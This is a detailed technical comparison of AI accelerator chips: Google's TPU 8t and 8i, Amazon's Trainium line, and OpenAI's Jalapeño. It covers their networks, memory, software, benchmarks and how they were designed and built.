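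Each Ironwood link carries 100 GB/s in each direction. Both eighth-generation chips double Ironwood's total link bandwidth to 19.2 terabits a second, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. That total appears to count both directions, so each chip would carry 1.2 TB/s each way, slightly less than Maia 200's 1.4 TB/s.

Google builds these pods from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, with electrical cables connecting the chips within each cube. Each cube has 16 optical links on each of its six faces, and these 96 links run to 48 optical circuit switches. Inside each switch, tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre into another. Google can turn the mirrors in milliseconds to change which cubes are neighbours, without moving a cable.

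This makes repairs much easier. A training job on 2,048 chips depends on 512 host computers, one for every four chips. If each host works 99.9% of the time, all 512 work at once only 60% of the time. Optical switches let Google replace a cube that contains a broken host with any spare cube. Four such jobs use 128 of the 144 cubes in an Ironwood pod, leaving 16 spare.

"If any one chip fails, computation stops," Google's infrastructure chief Amin Vahdat said in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*. The system then brings in a spare and restarts the job from the last saved state. If only a link fails, the 8t can route around it without stopping.

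The switches also make pods easier to fill. On TPU v3, a job that needed 128 chips had to wait for 128 idle chips next to each other. Since TPU v4, such a job can run on any two free cubes. Google can also put each cube into service as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for the whole pod. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that, as far as they knew, only TPUs had such switches. Microsoft announced optical switches for Maia 300 four months later, but it uses them to join racks, not to form a torus.

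Unlike Maia 300, the 8t has a separate scale-out network, called Virgo, beyond the pod. Virgo connects up to 134,000 chips through two layers of switches and gives each chip about 0.35 terabits per second of bandwidth.

### Boardfly and models with many experts

In a torus, data for a distant chip has to pass through many others. The farthest chip in a ring of eight is four steps away. For 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, the longest route is:

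$$\frac{8}{2}+\frac{8}{2}+\frac{16}{2}=16 \text{ hops}$$

Training mostly moves data between neighbouring chips, so long routes slow it little. A mixture of experts sends data much less predictably, because each expert layer selects experts separately for every token. If the experts are on different chips, each chip sends its tokens' data to the chips that hold the selected experts, which then send back the results. Any chip may need to send data to any other, and the layer cannot finish until the slowest message arrives.

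For the 8i, Google therefore replaced the torus with a layout called Boardfly. Each board holds four chips, and eight boards form a group in which every board has a direct copper link to every other. Up to 36 groups connect through optical switches. Each board has 16 outside connections and uses 11 inside the group. That leaves five per board, or 40 per group, enough for a direct link to each of the other 35 groups. Boardfly cuts the longest route in a pod of 1,024 chips from 16 hops to seven. A full pod has 1,152 chips, of which 1,024 are active, so the other 128 are probably spares.

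Shorter routes matter most for services that generate tokens quickly. If each hop takes 0.25 microseconds and a model has 60 expert layers with two exchanges in each, the 120 exchanges per token would take at most 0.48 milliseconds in transit on the torus and 0.21 on Boardfly. Saving 0.27 milliseconds would make little difference to a service that delivers a token every 20 milliseconds, but it would be roughly a quarter of the time if Google spread the model over enough chips to cut the time per token to about a millisecond. This fits Google's statement that the 8i improves most on Ironwood when large mixture-of-experts models have to answer quickly.

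Boardfly's short routes do not help when too many tokens need the same expert, because the chip that holds that expert becomes a bottleneck. *Fuse-All MoE Inference Kernel with Load Balancing on TPUs* (2026) describes software that places copies of busy experts on other chips in advance. The set of copied experts is fixed, so the method does not yet adapt when users' requests change. It also does not yet cover prefill.

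The 8i also has a circuit called the Collectives Acceleration Engine, which handles collectives, operations in which many chips combine their results, for example by adding partial sums. It sits on a separate die beside the network links, so the data doesn't have to travel to the compute dies or through HBM. Google says the engine cuts the on-chip delay of these operations by up to a factor of five. To make room for it, the 8i drops Ironwood's four SparseCores, processors that Google first built for recommendation systems and still includes in the 8t.

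### Software

A compiler called XLA turns a model into instructions for the TPU. It merges operations so that data moves to and from memory less often, and it plans the transfers between HBM and SRAM in advance. TPUs have no hardware caches for this data, so a poor plan leaves the matrix units idle. XLA also manages communication over the network, and Google says code written for Ironwood will run on Boardfly without changes.

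Google does not keep new TPUs compatible with old machine code. Each generation has wider instructions to control more hardware, so developers recompile their programs. This lets the designers change the chip freely, but it makes everyone depend on the compiler.

Google's developers mostly use JAX, a Python library for numerical computing that Google built around XLA. For the highest speed, they use a language called Pallas to write kernels, the small programs that do the heaviest calculations. Microsoft's low-level language for Maia has the same purpose.

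Most AI developers outside Google use PyTorch. Google's TorchTPU, which was available as a preview in April 2026, runs PyTorch programs on TPUs with their usual syntax. To serve models, customers can use vLLM or SGLang, two open-source programs that batch requests and manage the KV cache. Both have versions for JAX and for PyTorch.

Support for a tool does not guarantee good speed. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes changes that Google's engineers made to run open-weight models well, including new kernels for attention and for routing tokens to experts. It expects the software for outside customers to "mature rapidly", which implies that the software is not yet mature. Google's own models have an advantage because its engineers can tune them for a new TPU before anyone else can use it.

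### Broadcom, MediaTek and TSMC

Google designs its TPUs with outside partners. A design partner typically turns a customer's architecture into a physical layout and supplies standard parts, such as the circuits for fast links. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom was Google's only TPU design partner from 2015 until MediaTek joined in December 2025. NAND Research reports that Broadcom designs the 8t, code-named Sunfish, and MediaTek designs the 8i, code-named Zebrafish.

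TSMC, which also makes Maia, manufactures both chips. Tom's Hardware reports that they use TSMC's 3-nanometre family, while NAND Research says 2 nanometres. The 8i's memory is a generation behind Maia 300's, and if Tom's Hardware is right, its manufacturing process is also a generation behind that of Maia 300's compute chiplets.

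## Amazon's Trainium: one chip line for training and inference

Amazon began with separate chips for inference and training and later merged them, whereas Google split its TPU into a training chip and an inference chip in 2026. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched an inference chip called Inferentia in 2019. Gadi Hutt of Amazon's chip design group recalled in Futurum Group's *The Six Five On the Road with Gadi Hutt of Annapurna Labs* that most models then had only hundreds of millions of weights and that customers spent most of their money on running them. Amazon announced a training chip, Trainium, in December 2020, according to ALLPCB.

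The Trainium and Inferentia lines soon shared a design. AWS's *NKI and Neuron Architecture* groups the first Trainium and Inferentia2 as one generation of hardware, and lists only Trainium2 and Trainium3 after them. AWS sold Trainium2 for both training and inference. When Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said it would be "the best inference platform in the world", according to CRN's *AWS Trainium3 AI Is ‘The Best Inference Platform In The World’* (2025).

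At its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026, AWS announced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that handles only decode. This partly reverses AWS's move to a single chip line for training and inference. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, so Trainium3 is still the newest chip that most customers can use.

### What one design gains and loses

A company with one chip for both training and inference can move hardware between them as demand changes, an advantage that 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) describes. This helps most with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practising tasks. The model generates many attempts (inference), a program scores them, and training then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Maia is built for inference, so Microsoft would presumably do the training on other hardware.

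The drawback of using one chip for both training and inference is that it includes circuitry one of them doesn't need. For example, Trainium3 supports stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. Training changes weights by tiny amounts. If a format could store only whole numbers and each update added 0.1, ordinary rounding would discard every update. Stochastic rounding would add 1 about one time in ten, which is right on average. Inference never updates the weights, so it has much less use for stochastic rounding.

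Trainium3 is no worse balanced for decode than Microsoft's specialised Maia 200. It can do about 510 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM, compared with about 700 for Maia 200. A lower number means that less of the arithmetic hardware sits idle during decode. Maia 200 has the advantage in prefill because each chip can do four times as many FP4 operations per second.

For years, software limited Trainium more than the silicon did. In *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chen and Patel (2026) write that Trainium was historically great for inference but a poor fit for research training. A company that serves a model can tune its software for one structure that changes slowly, while researchers try many structures and need software that supports all of them. In March 2026 Techzine suggested that Trainium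 could avoid this difficulty by focusing on inference, though it called that something of a downgrade. Seven months later, Chen and Patel found that training on Trainium3 had become much easier.

### Inside a NeuronCore

Trainium3 was Amazon's first AI chip on a 3-nanometre process, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). It has two compute chiplets, each with four processors called NeuronCores and two stacks of HBM3E, as Tom's Hardware describes. Each NeuronCore has four main engines:

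| Engine | Work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Matrix multiplication | Applying a layer's weights |
| Vector | Results that each depend on many inputs | Normalising a list of numbers |
| Scalar | Results that each depend on one input | Applying the same function to every number |
| GPSIMD | General-purpose programs | Custom operations |

The tensor engine is a systolic array, like the matrix unit of a TPU, with 128 rows and 128 columns of cells. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* explains that each cell multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers per clock cycle and adds up the results. At 2.4 GHz, with each multiplication and each addition counted as one operation, the eight cores together reach the chip's official peak:

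$$8 \times 128 \times 128 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2.4 \times 10^9 \approx 2.52 \times 10^{15}$$

Each cell handles four pairs per cycle in FP8 but only one in BF16, so the chip runs BF16 at about a quarter of the FP8 rate. FP4 arithmetic is no faster than FP8, because each cell still handles four pairs per cycle. However, storing weights in FP4 instead of FP8 halves the weight data that the chip has to read during decode.

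Each core has two blocks of SRAM, which software manages directly. The larger, SBUF, holds 32 MB of inputs and results. The smaller, PSUM, holds 2 MB of sums from the tensor engine. Together the eight cores have 272 MB, the same as Maia 200. A layer of a model passes through them roughly like this:

1. Copy engines, of which the chip has 128, bring a block of weights from HBM into SBUF.
2. The tensor engine multiplies the block by the inputs and writes the sums to PSUM.
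3. If the matrix is too large for one block, the engine adds the next block's sums to those already in PSUM.
4. The vector or scalar engine processes the finished sums and puts the result in SBUF for the next layer.

SemiAnalysis tested the copy engines. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) report that Trainium3 can reach its peak HBM bandwidth even with small transfers, which they say Nvidia's GPUs cannot do. Amazon's engineers helped them validate the experiments. On Maia 200, matrix multiplications limited by memory reached at most 56% of the rated bandwidth. These results are relevant to decode, which consists largely of reading memory, but they don't prove Trainium3 is better at it, because one test measured transfers and the other measured whole multiplications.

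The vector engine has a new softmax instruction that subtracts the largest score from every score, computes the exponentials and adds them up in one operation. For the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, it computes the exponentials of 0, −1 and −2. The subtraction keeps the numbers from growing too large to store and doesn't change the weights. AWS says the instruction computes exponentials four times as fast as the scalar engine. Microsoft added its own softmax instructions to Maia 300, which it announced ten months after Trainium3's release.

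Separate processors called CC-Cores manage collective operations between chips. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 16 of them, while the company's guide for kernel programmers lists 20. The two documents also give different figures for memory bandwidth, 4.9 and 4.7 TB/s respectively. The copy engines support four priority classes for transfers, so data needed for a pending calculation can move ahead of less urgent traffic.

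### Trainium's figures

The Trainium4 column below multiplies Trainium3's figures by the ratios that AWS announced in December 2026.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 24.5 TB/s |
| Time to read all HBM once | 33 ms | 29 ms | 12 ms |
| Peak BF16 | 0.67 petaFLOPS | 0.67 petaFLOPS | Not announced |
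| Peak FP8 | 1.3 petaFLOPS | 2.5 petaFLOPS | At least 7.6 petaFLOPS (2025 target) |
| Peak FP4 | Not supported | 2.5 petaFLOPS | 25 petaFLOPS |
| Scale-up links | 1.3 TB/s | 2.6 TB/s | 5.1 TB/s |
| Largest scale-up group | 64 | 144 | 1,152 |

Trainium3 is no faster than Trainium2 at BF16 arithmetic, so customers who train in BF16 gain only from its memory and network, while those who train or serve models in FP8 get twice the arithmetic throughput. Trainium4 continues the shift to lower precision, with FP4 throughput growing much more than the original FP8 target. The line still serves both training and inference, but AWS has put most of the added throughput into the formats that inference uses most readily.

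Chip for chip, Trainium3 is well behind Maia 300. Serving 64 users, the invented model from the first section would need at least 23.3 milliseconds per step on one Trainium3 and at least 6.3 on one Maia 300. Amazon compensates for the smaller chip by using more chips, so performance depends more on the network between them.

### From a torus to switches

Amazon calls a group of chips joined by a scale-up network an UltraServer. In a Trainium2 server, 16 chips form a 4 × 4 torus. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture*, an UltraServer joins four of these servers by connecting each chip in a ring with the chips in the same position in the other three. The longest route is six hops, two along each dimension of the torus and two around the ring. Links between servers are also a bottleneck, with 256 GB/s per chip compared with 1,024 GB/s inside a server.

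Trainium3 replaces this layout with switches. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes two sizes of UltraServer, a smaller one with four servers of 16 chips each and a larger one with 36 servers of four chips each. In the larger one, a first-level switch connects the four chips in each server, and second-level switches connect the servers. Data for a distant chip no longer has to pass through other chips.

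AWS says it chose this network for mixture-of-experts models and for inference that generates text token by token. Google moved its inference chip away from the torus for similar reasons, but kept the torus for its training chip, where most traffic goes to neighbouring chips. Amazon has only one design, so its training customers also pay for switches, with extra chips and power that a torus would not need, although they benefit from them if they train mixture-of-experts models.

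The larger UltraServer has 20.7 TB of HBM and 706 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A Maia 300 rack has 27.6 TB and about 1,730 TB/s with only 96 accelerators. Amazon advertises that the larger UltraServer has up to 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 UltraServer. About half of that improvement comes from having 2.25 times as many chips, and the rest from the higher FP8 speed of each chip.

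Amazon puts the communication delay between chips at just under 10 microseconds. With that delay, the 120 exchanges per token in the earlier eight-chip example would take up to 1.2 milliseconds, on top of at least 2.9 milliseconds for reading memory. Amazon doesn't specify the message size or the distance it travels, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 4 microseconds that Microsoft estimated for Maia 200.

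Outside the UltraServer, data travels over a separate scale-out network, Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). It provides 200 gigabits (25 GB) a second per chip, only 1 or 2% of the scale-up bandwidth, so Trainium3 customers have a strong reason to keep each copy of a model inside one UltraServer. Its 144 chips have plenty of room, even for a model with a trillion weights. Maia 300 uses one Ethernet network for both scale-up and scale-out traffic.

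### A second chip for fast decode

Adding ordinary chips speeds up decode, the stage that generates the answer, only until communication between the chips takes up most of the time. Trainium3SR instead uses faster memory, keeping the data for decode in SRAM on the chip, as Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. Trainium3 processes the prompt and passes the work over EFA to the SRAM chip for decode.

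AWS demonstrated the system with Ergo, its own open-weight model. Ergo generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chip. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes Ergo as a mixture of experts with 1.1 trillion weights, 55 billion of them used for each token. If those weights take 4 bits each, the system must read 27.5 GB from memory per token. Serving one user at 2,200 tokens a second would therefore take about 60 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the full HBM bandwidth of 12 Trainium3 chips. Speculative decoding would reduce this requirement.

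That speed comes with less capacity. The system must keep all of Ergo's weights available, because the model may select any expert for the next token. At 4 bits, the weights would take about 550 GB, which would fill the SRAM of about 2,000 Trainium3 chips at 272 MB each. Either the new chip must have much more SRAM than a Trainium3, or the system must spread the model over many chips or keep some of the weights elsewhere. Such a system makes most sense for customers who will pay more for quick answers, such as users of coding agents that have to finish one step before starting the next.

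Amazon had already sought outside help with decode in March, when it formed a partnership with Cerebras, whose chips each take up a whole silicon wafer. Techzine considers Cerebras especially strong in that phase. With its own SRAM chip, Amazon now divides inference more sharply than Microsoft, which uses the same Maia hardware for prefill and decode. Amazon still uses Trainium for training, prefill and ordinary decode, but the case for a single design no longer covers the fastest services.

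### Trainium4 and Nvidia's links

Garman said at the conference that Trainium4 would have ten times Trainium3's FP4 performance, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). AWS expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers to be in production in the second half of 2027. By these figures, each chip would have the same memory capacity as a Maia 300 and about a third more memory bandwidth.

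A year earlier, the targets were six times the FP4 performance and four times the bandwidth. 智东西 attributes part of the increase to AI agents that helped design the chip. The agents ran hundreds of parallel experiments on saving power. Formal methods, which check a circuit's logic mathematically, ruled out designs that gave wrong results, and simulations ranked the rest. In less than a week, the agents made one important circuit for training 30% more energy-efficient.

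Garman also said Trainium4 would be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. A chip that does ten times the arithmetic at twice the efficiency would draw five times the power, unless AWS measures efficiency on something other than peak FP4 arithmetic.

The chip has a new way to store numbers, called Computed Permutation Trellis Coding (CPTC). If the 16 values of an ordinary 4-bit format are evenly spaced, several are wasted on extremes, because most of a model's weights lie near the middle of the range. In AWS's demonstration, even spacing achieved 78% of the possible precision, or about 3.1 bits out of 4. Spacing the values more closely near the middle raised this to 84%.

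CPTC encodes up to 256 numbers together and reached 98%. In trellis coding, the bits for one number also affect which values are available for the next, so the encoder can look for the sequence that best fits the whole group. Hardware decodes the numbers, which adds almost no work for the compute engines. The method covers 1 to 6 bits, which includes Maia 300's formats below 3 bits.

AWS also reports that CPTC compressed the KV cache by a factor of 3.54 with almost no loss of quality. In the running example, that would shrink the 64 users' caches from 64 GB to 18 GB and the data read per step from 114 GB to 68 GB. Weight compression alone helps less as conversations grow, so cache compression may be the more useful result for agents. AWS ran the tests itself, and customers can't try the hardware until 2027.

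In December 2025, Amazon said it was designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's scale-up links that other companies can build into their chips. Trainium and GPU servers could then share racks based on MGX, Nvidia's modular server design. The figures from December 2026 are for Amazon's own link, NeuronLink, with twice the bandwidth of Trainium3's link and up to 1,152 chips in a group. They don't show which systems would use NVLink, or whether a single group could mix GPUs with Trainium chips.

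### Neuron and what customers had to rewrite

Neuron is Amazon's software for Trainium and Inferentia. Its compiler translates models written in PyTorch or JAX into instructions for the chips' engines. Programmers who want more control write kernels in the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), which serves a similar purpose to Microsoft's low-level language for Maia and Google's Pallas.

AWS advertises that existing PyTorch and JAX code runs without changes. For PyTorch users, that was far from true of the older software. PyTorch normally carries out each operation when the program reaches it. Neuron relied instead on PyTorch/XLA, which recorded operations and compiled them together later. Chen and Patel describe what customers had to change as a result:

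- They added commands to the training loop to mark where a recorded step ended.
- They replaced PyTorch's standard tools for dividing a model among chips with special XLA versions.

A newer version, TorchNeuron, runs operations immediately and supports the standard tools. In theory, most programs need only the device name changed from "cuda" to "neuron". SemiAnalysis's engineers used it for a couple of weeks and liked it, but ran into bugs and judged it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". AWS hired the head of Google's equivalent project to work on it.

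Custom kernels written in CUDA for Nvidia's GPUs have to be rewritten for Trainium, because changing the device name is not enough. The programmer must also arrange the data to suit Trainium's tensor engine. For example, if a kernel multiplies rows of 512 FP8 numbers, each cell takes four numbers at a time, and these must come from positions 128 apart. The programmer therefore has to store numbers 1, 129, 257 and 385 side by side, then 2, 130, 258 and 386, and so on. Every 32 numbers also share a scaling factor, and these factors need their own layout.

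These programmers still cannot use some of the hardware's features. According to AWS's guide, NKI does not yet support the four priority classes for transfers, or an instruction that gathers scattered data from SRAM in one go. At Trainium3's launch, software could treat each NeuronCore as a separate device or combine them in pairs, according to SemiAnalysis, so it had to treat each chip as at least four devices. SemiAnalysis said this suited expert kernel engineers at Amazon and Anthropic, a major user of the chips.

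Amazon has tried to make Trainium easier to program in two ways. In December 2025 it planned to release the NKI compiler and its libraries as open source, followed by the main graph compiler, so that outside developers could find and fix problems. It also trains AI models to speed up Trainium code. A model tries different versions of a program, is scored on how fast each one runs, and uses data from Amazon's profiler, Neuron Explorer, to work out why some are faster. If such models become good at writing kernels, customers will find unfamiliar hardware easier to adopt, which would help Microsoft and Google as well as Amazon.

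## OpenAI's Jalapeño: a first chip for language models

Unlike Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which rent out computing power, OpenAI mainly develops models, and it designed its first chip to run them. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled this chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. They promised performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art" (OpenAI, 2026) but gave no figures, and Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, noted that they disclosed few details. The specifications came two months later in a conference talk, which ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers slide by slide.

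Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip* (Lorica, 2026) that the company wanted to lower the cost of inference. *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jalapeño is not meant for training and that OpenAI has no plans to sell it.

### One large die with local memory

Like Maia 200, Jalapeño has a single compute die about as large as a lithography machine can print. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process. Six stacks of HBM4 hold 216 GB and deliver 15.4 TB/s, and a separate chiplet handles the links to other chips. Samsung probably supplies the memory, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026). With 64 users, the invented model from the first section would take at least 7.4 milliseconds per step on a Jalapeño, compared with 6.3 on a Maia 300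 and 13.3 on Google's TPU 8i.

The matrix unit is a systolic array that holds the weights in place, like a TPU's. Shan, Xie and Nanos write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), a SemiAnalysis report, that it also handles smaller blocks, so matrices that don't divide evenly into large blocks leave fewer cells unused. A 600-by-600 matrix, for example, would fill 61% of the 256-by-256 blocks needed to cover it, but 88% of the 64-by-64 blocks. Peak performance in MXFP4 is 13.4 petaFLOPS.

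OpenAI divides the processor cores and the HBM into slices. Each group of cores has a short path to its own slice of memory, and software places the weights and KV caches so that most reads take that path. Cores combine results over a dedicated on-chip network, while a more general one carries other traffic. OpenAI chose this arrangement to cut delays, whereas Maia 300 has near and far memory because of its chiplets.

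Jalapeño differs most from the other three chips in how it manages on-chip memory. Microsoft, Google and Amazon let software decide what goes into SRAM. Jalapeño's cores have a hardware cache, and they can start on later instructions while an earlier one waits for data. This removes some of the fixed delays that slow down small batches. But the chip has to fetch data before the cores need it, or they sit idle. Microsoft's designers rejected caches because they take extra area and energy. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, software-managed transfers are more predictable, and OpenAI uses Codex, its coding agent, to find a good fetching pattern for each kind of calculation.

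### The rack and its network

A Jalapeño system fills two racks side by side. One has 128 accelerators in 16 trays, and the other has the 16 host computers that manage them. A single Maia 300 rack, which includes its hosts, has fewer accelerators but the same amount of HBM.

| | Jalapeño | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute silicon | One die, 3 nm | Four chiplets, 2 nm |
| HBM4 per accelerator | 216 GB | 288 GB |
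| Bandwidth per accelerator | 15.4 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Rated power per accelerator | 700 W | 1 kW |
| Accelerators per system | 128 | 96 |
| HBM per system | 27.6 TB | 27.6 TB |
| Bandwidth per system | 1,970 TB/s | 1,730 TB/s |
| Power per system | About 160 kW | Up to 167 kW |
| Largest group | 2,048 | 12,288 |

Jalapeño has 22% more memory bandwidth per watt based on the chips' power ratings. For whole systems, the lead is 18% if the host rack draws the 31 kW that Shan and colleagues expect in production, and 6% if it draws the 50 kW that OpenAI allocates.

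Each accelerator can send 0.6 TB/s to others in its rack, through six trays of switches, and 0.2 TB/s to other racks. The total of 0.8 TB/s is a little over half of Maia 200's 1.4 TB/s. OpenAI uses the faster links for tensor parallelism and the slower ones for expert parallelism, much as Microsoft does. Shan and colleagues put the scale-up network at about 10% of the system's cost.

### The same chips for prefill and decode

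OpenAI runs prefill and decode on the same Jalapeño chips, and the KV cache stays where prefill created it. Each chip shuts off circuits that the current phase doesn't need. Microsoft runs the two phases on separate groups of Maia chips, and Amazon has begun to use a separate chip for fast decode.

OpenAI justifies this by arguing that demand keeps shifting. Suppose an operator has 100 chips and assigns 60 to prefill and 40 to decode to match the workload. If decode then grows to 60% of the work, the 40 decode chips become a bottleneck. The system can do only as much work as 67 well-assigned chips, and about 33 prefill chips sit idle until the operator reassigns them.

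The choice surprised Shan and colleagues, because GPUs gain significantly from separating the phases, even when both phases run on the same type of chip. They think separation can still be the better choice where demand is large, steady and predictable. Microsoft can also limit the idle time, since its schedulers can move spare Maia accelerators where they are needed.

### Tests against Nvidia's Blackwell

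OpenAI published its first measurements of Jalapeño in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The tests used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. They compared Jalapeño with two Nvidia Blackwell systems, the GB200 and GB300. In the main tests, every system generated one token per pass, without speculative decoding. OpenAI divided throughput by the rated power of each package: 700 W for Jalapeño, 1,200 W for the GB200 and 1,400 W for the GB300. Jalapeño actually drew 550 W or less.

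| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens/s per kW, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Fastest tokens/s for one user | Shortest time for a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1,459 and 535 | 1.03 s and 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 700 and 169 | 1.65 s and 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 1T | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 694 and 182 | 1.56 s and 5.31 s |

The throughput figures count "mixed" tokens, which probably means prompt and answer tokens together. If so, about eight in nine are prompt tokens.

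OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis's staff verified the runs in person at OpenAI's lab. They also confirmed that the models scored about as well on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, as they do on Nvidia's chips.

Jalapeño has higher throughput per kilowatt than Nvidia's GB300, but one GB300 package produces more tokens. Multiplying throughput per kilowatt by rated power gives about 13,700 tokens a second for one Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 16,500 for one GB300. The GB300's output is 20% higher on DeepSeek R1 and 30% higher on Kimi K2.5. OpenAI therefore needs more packages for the same output, which is a reasonable trade if it runs out of power before it runs out of money or space, as Shan and colleagues say is the case.

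The largest advantage OpenAI reports for Jalapeño over the GB300 is 104-fold, in throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1. This was measured at 169 tokens a second per user, the fastest the GB300 could go. At that speed the GB300 can serve very few users at once, and its throughput drops to 118 tokens a second per kilowatt. Jalapeño can serve a large batch of users at the same speed, so its throughput is 12,258. The 104-fold figure matters for services that need very quick answers. When each system runs at its peak throughput, the advantage is 1.5 to 1.9 times.

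Memory bandwidth accounts for little of the time a single user waits. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, or 20 GB in MXFP4. Eight Jalapeños could read that in 0.16 milliseconds, but each token took 1.43 milliseconds. If the test used at least eight chips, most of that time went on something other than reading weights, probably delays in moving data and coordinating the chips. OpenAI designed the memory slices and on-chip networks to reduce these delays.

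Operators of Nvidia systems often use multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding. When OpenAI compared Jalapeño with a GB300 using this technique on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times in throughput per kilowatt and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in latency. OpenAI expects the technique to make Jalapeño three to five times as fast, but has not yet shown this on the chip. It is also waiting for a revised version of the chip, which Shan and colleagues say should deliver about 25% more performance per watt.

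InferenceX tests single questions, which are easier to serve than an agent's long series of steps, and SemiAnalysis had not seen Jalapeño run its newer benchmark for agents. Shan and colleagues also think Jalapeño should be compared with Nvidia's newer Rubin chip rather than Blackwell, because Jalapeño and Rubin both use HBM4. They made that comparison using Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, at almost the same cost per token, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding.

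### What the nine months covered

OpenAI says in the summary of its June announcement that it developed Jalapeño "from design to production in nine months". According to the body of the announcement, the nine months ended at tape-out, when designers send the finished layout to the factory and no chip has been made yet.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | Concept for the architecture |
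| About February 2025 | First code describing the circuits; the nine months begin |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| Early 2026 | Codex runs on sample chips |
| August 2026 | First published measurements |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment |
| 2027 | Planned increase in production, mostly late in the year |

Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out and still call that extremely fast. The planned deployment comes about 22 months after the first circuit code, so the nine months cover less than half of that period. Google took 15 months to design, build and install its first TPU, although that was a much simpler chip.

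After tape-out, the factory makes samples and engineers test them for faults, which may require a revised version of the chip. The manufacturer then has to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* names system integration and mature software as further requirements. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and preparing to operate it at scale.

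### How OpenAI's models helped

OpenAI says it used its models to explore possible designs, shorten the cycle of measuring and checking each change, and improve the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report that AI shrank the matrix engine by 10% and the vector units by 8%, which leaves room for more computing power on the die.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Business Insider that the model had a narrower role (*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, 2026). Engineers gave it components they had already optimised, and it searched for better parameters. This made the components significantly smaller and saved weeks. A few weeks would be a modest part of the schedule, so other factors probably mattered more. Shan and colleagues mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a strong team.

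The evidence that AI helped to program the chip is better. OpenAI's engineers write kernels, some of them about 3,000 lines long, in Gluon, a language built on Triton. Using Codex, the team got all three test models running fast within two months, although none had been part of the production plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. OpenAI had no kernel for DeepSeek's type of attention until it prepared for the benchmark.

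### OpenAI, Broadcom and Celestica

Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) credits OpenAI with the core design. Broadcom turned that design into a physical chip and supplies the network switches, while Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, supplies the boards and racks. Broadcom has also long helped design Google's TPUs, so OpenAI did not have to develop that expertise itself.

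In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced an agreement to deploy 10 gigawatts of these systems by the end of 2029. Tom's Hardware reports that they had already worked together for more than 18 months, so their collaboration began well before the nine-month period.

### Designing the model and the chip together

A company that develops both the model and the chip can change either to suit the other. Qwen 2.5 7B, the small model in the Maia example, has four sets of keys and values in each layer. Developers designing it for a chip with little memory could have used two sets, halving the KV cache at some risk to quality. A cloud company that runs other developers' models has to accept their design choices. OpenAI also knows which models it will release next and can prepare the software early.

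Cloud companies can do this too if they have their own models, as Google does with Gemini. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that a company building its own chip had "better have" its own model, and that Microsoft would design its silicon in a close loop with its MAI models.

The public tests don't show how much OpenAI gains from this, because the company did not design Jalapeño around any of the three models. OpenAI says the chip's lead was wider in internal tests on its own frontier models, but it gave no figures.

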